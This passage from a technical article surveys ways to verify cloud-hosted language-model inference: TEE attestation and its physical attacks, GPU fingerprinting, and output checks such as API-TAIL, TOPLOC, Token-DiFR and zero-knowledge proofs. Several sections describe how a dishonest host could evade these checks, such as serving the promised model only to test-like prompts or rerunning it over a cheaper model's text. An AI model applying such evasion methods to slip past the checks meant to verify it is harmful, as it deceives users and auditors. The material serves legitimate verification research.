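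| Witness registry | Similar to POE | Fails if the tampering follows the visit | Helps only if the witnesses are independent and return often |
| PCC on Google Cloud | The attacker must also defeat a second root of trust | The technician must also defeat a second root of trust | Depends on whether Google controls one of the two roots |

The technician is a realistic threat because TEE.fail takes only about 15 minutes, according to the forum post's estimate. The post adds that large data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, so an attacker would need help from several people who might talk. But the technician has to succeed only once, because with POE's default settings, a key taken from an endorsed server could remain useful for years, and the attacker could use it from anywhere.

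PCC's second root makes that key much less useful, since Titan would not attest the attacker's computer. The technician could still try to read data from the server itself. Under PCC's non-targetability rule, an attacker should not be able to steer a chosen person's requests to a compromised machine, so a technician who opened one server would expect to see a small, random share of the traffic. The hospital does not get this protection if it sends all its notes to one rented server.

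None of the methods fully withstands a dishonest cloud company. Google makes Titan, owns the buildings and has physical access to the Intel processors. If Intel and Titan are the two roots for a component, Google could in principle extract the Intel key with an interposer and have its own chip provide the other signature. It also has plenty of genuine Blackwell GPUs to supply borrowed reports. The two roots are therefore less independent when the attacker is Google than when it is a thief who steals one key. Apple could reduce the problem by requiring evidence that Google cannot produce or extract, but its announcement is not that detailed.

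### Relying on a few large operators

These remedies again require some of the trust that confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. A reader of the forum post objected on these grounds, asking whether its argument was simply that TEEs don't work and everyone should trust Google, Microsoft or Amazon. The author, who works for a blockchain company that uses TEEs, replied that the 2025 attacks require possession of the server and that the large cloud companies can keep attackers away from theirs, but accepted that relying on a few companies is a drawback.

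The reply is convincing for a customer who mainly fears a stranger or a rogue administrator. If the TEE is intact and the owner is verified, an attacker can't read the hospital's notes just by controlling the hypervisor, and generally needs to reach the physical machine or find a new flaw. The hospital also knows which company to hold responsible if either happens.

It is less convincing for someone who fears the cloud company itself or a government with power over it. The post cites the more than 11,000 national security letters that the US government issued in 2023. These letters can require a company to hand over records and keep the request secret. They are an imperfect example, because reading prompts inside a TEE would require the company to attack its own system. Still, a signed statement that the server belongs to Google would not reassure a customer who worried about what a court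 could order Google to do.

Using several operators would reduce the trust placed in each one, and would help accuracy at the expense of secrecy. If the hospital sent the same notes to three providers, one honest provider might be enough to reveal that another had altered an answer, but any of the three could leak the notes. The post suggests splitting the data cryptographically so that no single provider sees all of it. This adds delay and network traffic, which would be a serious burden for a large language model.

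POE could at least widen the choice of operators. A smaller company such as OVH could sign for its own servers in the same format as Google, and a customer could choose an operator in a country whose courts it trusted. Customers would still have to judge whether the smaller company guarded its buildings as well as Google does. Removing the need for that judgement would require chips whose secrets can't be extracted even by someone who opens them. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on open designs for chips that regenerate their keys from tiny physical variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. The signing chip alone is a four-year research programme, and a complete TEE would take longer.

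## 2024 to 2026: checking the output instead of the hardware

An attacker who opens a server can steal a signing key, so some researchers try to work out what produced an answer without relying on a key. They examine the text itself or numbers recorded during the calculation. Some tests are meant to identify the type of GPU, and others to check that the right model ran.

### Why two GPUs disagree in the last digit

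Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because of this rounding, the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004:

- If it works from left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. Adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again.
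- If it starts with the two small numbers, 0.004 + 0.004 = 0.008. Then 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

A GPU splits a long sum into many parts, and different types of GPU split it differently. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 10,000 products that should total exactly 1. An A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

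These differences build up inside a language model and occasionally change the text it produces. The model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, which determines how likely that token is relative to the others. Wimbauer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The model gave "No" a probability of 62% on a server with an A100, but gave "Yes" 56% on one with an H100. The two servers also ran different software, so the GPU may not explain the whole change.

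### Identifying the GPU from a model's answers

In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024), Zhang, Foerster and colleagues used these differences to identify GPUs. Their main method for language models needs the logits as well as the text, and a copy of the same model on every type of GPU the host might be using. They asked each system for random words 256 times and trained a classifier to recognise patterns in the digits of the logits.

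In one test, the classifier had to distinguish 18 combinations of three GPUs, two number formats and three versions of the software for one step of the calculation. It was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. In another test, which used a 70-billion-parameter model on servers with H100s and three other types of GPU, its accuracy reached 97.3%.

The approach could not distinguish the RTX 8000 from the RTX 2080 Ti, two GPUs of the same generation, because their calculations gave identical results. The batch size, which is the number of requests a GPU processes together, also changes the logits, so the tester has to match it. The researchers also trained the classifier on other models, as a customer without a copy of the host's model would have to. Its accuracy in identifying only the number format then ranged from 23% to 60%, compared with 25% for guessing.

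Many hosts don't return logits, so Wimbauer and colleagues developed a test that needs only text. They wrote prompts whose answers could change with a tiny numerical difference, such as yes-or-no questions and requests to repeat a string of rare characters. They trained classifiers on 30 systems with H100s, A100s or L4s. At temperature zero, which removes randomness from the choice of tokens, the classifiers needed only 113 prompts to identify the GPU every time.

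At higher temperatures, average accuracy fell to between 58% and 78%, even though the researchers sent each prompt 50 times. Guessing would give 33%. When they trained the classifier at one temperature and tested it at another, accuracy was only 34% to 42%.

These results assume that the host is not trying to hide its hardware. Wimbauer and colleagues treat the tester as an attacker and suggest that providers defend against it by adding noise or limiting the number of prompts. A host that had quietly installed A100s could use the same defenses. It could also keep one H100 for prompts that look like a test. The method does not suit closed models, because the tester cannot run them on reference hardware. For an open-weight model, the hospital could treat an unexpected result as a reason to question the host, but an expected result would be only weak evidence that the host is using the promised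 GPU.

### No numerical trace of confidential mode

Zhang and colleagues cite GPUs running without a TEE as one reason to identify hardware. Their method might detect an A100, but it should not detect an H100 with confidential mode off. Neither research group tested the H100 case, but this conclusion follows from how confidential mode works.

Encryption is exactly reversible, so when the H100 decrypts the weights and the hospital's notes, it gets the same bits it would have received without encryption. If it runs the same programs on the same batch in the same order, it rounds every sum the same way and produces identical logits. Zhang and colleagues call a set of systems with identical results an "equivalence class", and no test of the output alone can distinguish two members of the same class.

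Confidential mode could change the last digits indirectly. It slows communication, so a busy server might group requests into different batches. But batches change constantly on any shared server, so a different last digit would not show whether confidential mode was on.

Speed is a slightly better clue. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100 with and without a TEE. For a single request, the first token took 71 milliseconds with the TEE and 65 without it. Because the substitute is faster, a host could hide the difference by waiting six milliseconds. SAGE's timed checksum relied on the substitute being slower than the genuine chip, which is much harder to hide.

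Even a perfect check on the answer would not protect the hospital's notes, because copying them does not change the answer.

### Detecting a different model

Replacing the model usually changes the output far more than replacing the GPU does. Comparing model names was enough to catch the swap at NEAR AI in May 2026, but a dishonest host would report the name the customer expected.

Cai and colleagues found weaknesses in several tests that use only text. Asking a model to identify itself does not work well, because the host can instruct it to give another name. A statistical comparison of two sets of answers detected some quantized models, but did no better than chance when the host used the quantized copy for only 20% of requests. Honest hosts would fail a test that requires exact matches, because the researchers never got an exact match between a commercial service and their own copy of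 the same model across 100 prompts at temperature zero.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a newer test for a host that substitutes a cheaper model only some of the time:

1. The auditor sends 200 prompts and receives ordinary text.
2. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the promised model over each answer and calculates how surprising the answer is to that model.
3. The auditor finds the single temperature that brings the scores closest to balancing around zero. This removes most differences that affect every answer, such as an undisclosed setting.
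4. The auditor counts the answers that are still very surprising and compares the count with a threshold from honest configurations.

The score for one answer is

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*²

For each token, *s* is how surprising it was, *H* is how surprising the model's own choice would be on average, and *σ*² is the variance. An answer counts as suspicious if *z* is above 3.

The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 services that appeared to be honest. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

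The test missed some substitutions between closely related models. In one setting, it never detected the substitution when Qwen3.6-27B produced 10% of the answers in place of Qwen3.8-27B, even with 400 prompts. The honest group included services that advertised 8-bit weights, so the test is not designed to catch a host that quantizes a model to that level.

### TOPLOC: a record of the calculation

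A host that cooperates can provide better evidence than text. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, have it save a small record of the model's internal values, which a verifier can check later:

1. Once every 32 tokens, the host takes the values from the model's last hidden layer and selects the 128 largest. Rounding affects large values least.
2. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial, which takes up 258 bytes, and sends this with the answer.
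3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the complete answer into its own copy of the model. It can process all the tokens at once, which is much faster than generating them one by one.
4. The verifier compares its values with the host's. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The verifier rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects the record if the remaining mantissas differ by more than 10 on average, or if their median difference is above 8.

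Ong and colleagues tested three models on A100s and consumer RTX 4090s, with 400 prompts and 512 new tokens per answer. Honest runs on different hardware had at most 20 mismatched exponents. Secretly adding an instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. The test had no false positives or false negatives. For a 13-billion-parameter model, creating the record added 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds.

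The generous threshold prevents false alarms, but it also makes TOPLOC accept an RTX 4090's output in place of an A100's. The fingerprinting tests rely on the same differences that TOPLOC has to ignore.

TOPLOC has trouble distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit calculations because the margin between them is small. A host can also have a cheaper model write the answer, then run the promised model once on the finished text. The record would be valid because the promised model did process that text.

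### Token-DiFR: repeating the random choices

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness by checking how the host chose each token. The choice depends on random numbers that the software generates from a starting value called a seed, so a verifier that knows the seed can generate the same numbers.

For each possible token *i*, the software calculates

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ

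where *ℓ*ᵢ is the token's logit, *T* is the temperature and *g*ᵢ is the random number for that token. It chooses the token with the highest total. The verifier repeats this calculation and subtracts the total for the host's token from the highest total it found. The result is zero if both chose the same token.

Suppose the verifier's best token has a total of 8.31 and the host chose one with 8.30. The 0.01 difference is probably due to rounding. If the host's token had a total of 5.10, the difference would be 3.21, which is much harder to explain. The verifier caps very large differences, averages the results over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

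Karvonen and colleagues tested three models in nine configurations each, with about a million tokens per configuration. The honest configurations included both A100s and H200s, so this test also accepts a change of GPU. The altered ones used 4-bit weights, a compressed cache, a slightly higher temperature or the wrong seed.

More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. Within 300 tokens, Token-DiFR separated 4-bit weights from honest runs with a score above 0.999 at a 1% false-alarm rate, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Detecting an 8-bit cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one 30-billion-parameter model, the basic score could not detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from mixed hardware. For the same model, one honest software package differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit cache did, so the main comparison excludes that package.

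The host does no extra work and sends no extra data. The verifier has to process the answers again, but it can check a random sample, and processing a finished answer typically has three to five times the throughput of generating one. A related method, Activation-DiFR, has the host send compressed internal values. It detects 4-bit weights within two tokens and uses 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods. Like TOPLOC, it can't show which model generated the text.

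Customers can use these methods only for models whose weights they have. Token-DiFR also requires the host to accept a known seed and disclose how it chooses tokens. No seed is needed at temperature zero, but a dishonest host could run the right model only for those requests. The hospital would also need a trusted machine that could run the model and read the notes, and it would learn of a problem only after sending the notes.

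### Zero-knowledge proofs in 2026

A zero-knowledge proof lets a host prove that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights. The customer can check the proof without running the model again. To create the proof, the host has to translate the model into arithmetic that the proof system supports, which usually means replacing floating-point numbers. Generating the proof then takes far more computation than running the model.

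dcolley (2026), in *Verifiable AI Inference*, a personal survey from May, collects several recent results. The table combines one of them with two older figures from Karvonen and colleagues. The last column assumes that every token needs a separate proof.

| System | Model | Proving time | 500-token summary | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2,646 seconds per token | About 15 days | Karvonen and colleagues |
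| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per run of the model | About 4.6 days | Karvonen and colleagues |
| zkPyTorch | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | About 150 seconds per token on one CPU core | About 21 hours | dcolley |

The zkLLM figure of 803 seconds excludes another 986 seconds for a cryptographic commitment. Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time to check a proof, while Karvonen and colleagues describe it as the time to generate one. dcolley's figure of under 15 minutes to generate a proof supports Karvonen and colleagues.

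NANOZK, a 2026 system, proves each layer of a model separately. According to dcolley, checking a layer takes 24 milliseconds, and proving is 5.7 times faster than with an older tool, EZKL. Neither figure is the time needed to prove a complete answer from a large model. Another 2026 proposal reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds by revealing only a few randomly chosen parts of the calculation, but a single check might miss a false answer.

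Faster proofs would still not keep the hospital's notes secret from its host, because the host that creates the proof normally has the notes in readable form. The "zero-knowledge" property only limits what the person checking the proof learns.

### Output checks compared with attestation

| Method | Model | Chip | Secrecy from the host | Single response | Whom or what the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
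| GPU fingerprinting | The tester must already know it | Probable type | None | No, it needs many responses | The reference systems, and the host not to disguise its hardware |
| API-TAIL | Detects many substitutes | Nothing | None | No, it judges a batch | The auditor's copy of the model |
| TOPLOC | Shows that the model processed the text | Nothing | None | Yes, but not which model wrote it | Whoever repeats the calculation |
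| Token-DiFR | Checks the model and its choice of tokens | Nothing | None | Only if the response is long or the change is large | Whoever repeats the calculation, and the disclosed sampling method |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proves that the committed weights were used | Nothing | None | Yes | The proof system and the published commitment to the weights |
| CPU and GPU attestation | Only if the evidence covers the weights | Make, identity and state | Yes, if the chips withstand attack | Only if an attested key signs it | The chips' makers, the attested software and whoever guards the server |

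Attestation is the only method in the table that can keep the notes from the host, and the hospital can check the attestation before sending the notes. The output checks are more useful for a customer who cares about getting the right model and does not mind if the host reads the prompt.

### Combining the methods

Tinfoil's Modelwrap system adds the model check that attestation lacks in the table's "Model" column, without repeating any calculation. As dcolley describes it, Modelwrap publishes one fingerprint for all of a model's weight files. The confidential VM checks each block of weights when reading it, and the user compares the attested fingerprint with the published one. This works only if the CPU's quote is trustworthy.

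Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, propose a system that does not rely on attestation alone. It has three layers:

1. A confidential server with an H100 runs the model and signs fingerprints of the prompt and response. The user can accept the answer provisionally at once.
2. Independent challengers repeat the calculation and dispute wrong answers. The two sides narrow the dispute to one operation, which a program on a blockchain or a trusted verifier recomputes.
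3. A random draw, with a probability of about 1%, sometimes forces the host to produce a zero-knowledge proof.

A host loses a deposit if it cheats and gets caught. If *P* is the chance of detection, *G* the gain from cheating and *L* the deposit at risk, cheating does not pay when

(1 − *P*) · *G* < *P* · *L*

With a 1% chance of detection, the deposit would have to be more than 99 times the gain. But the algorithm draws once per batch to decide whether to check it, and then checks only one response. In a batch of 100, the random check would catch a particular false answer only once in 10,000 times, so the deposit would have to be about 10,000 times the gain.

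Checking 1% of all responses would take a lot of computing. Chan and colleagues write that a proof for a 70-billion-parameter model takes hours. Even if each proof took only one hour, the checks would add an average of 36 seconds of computing per response. They report 99% of normal throughput, based on simulations.

Active challengers would improve the odds, but they need to read the prompt to repeat the calculation, and the system encrypts it so that only the TEE can read it. Chan and colleagues expect most disputes to reveal only some intermediate values, but this does not explain how a challenger would notice the wrong answer in the first place. The hospital could give challengers its notes, but that would defeat the purpose of encrypting them.

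The penalties also apply only to wrong answers. A host with a forged CPU quote could run the promised model correctly on an ordinary GPU and copy the notes. It would still pass every challenge and proof and keep its deposit.
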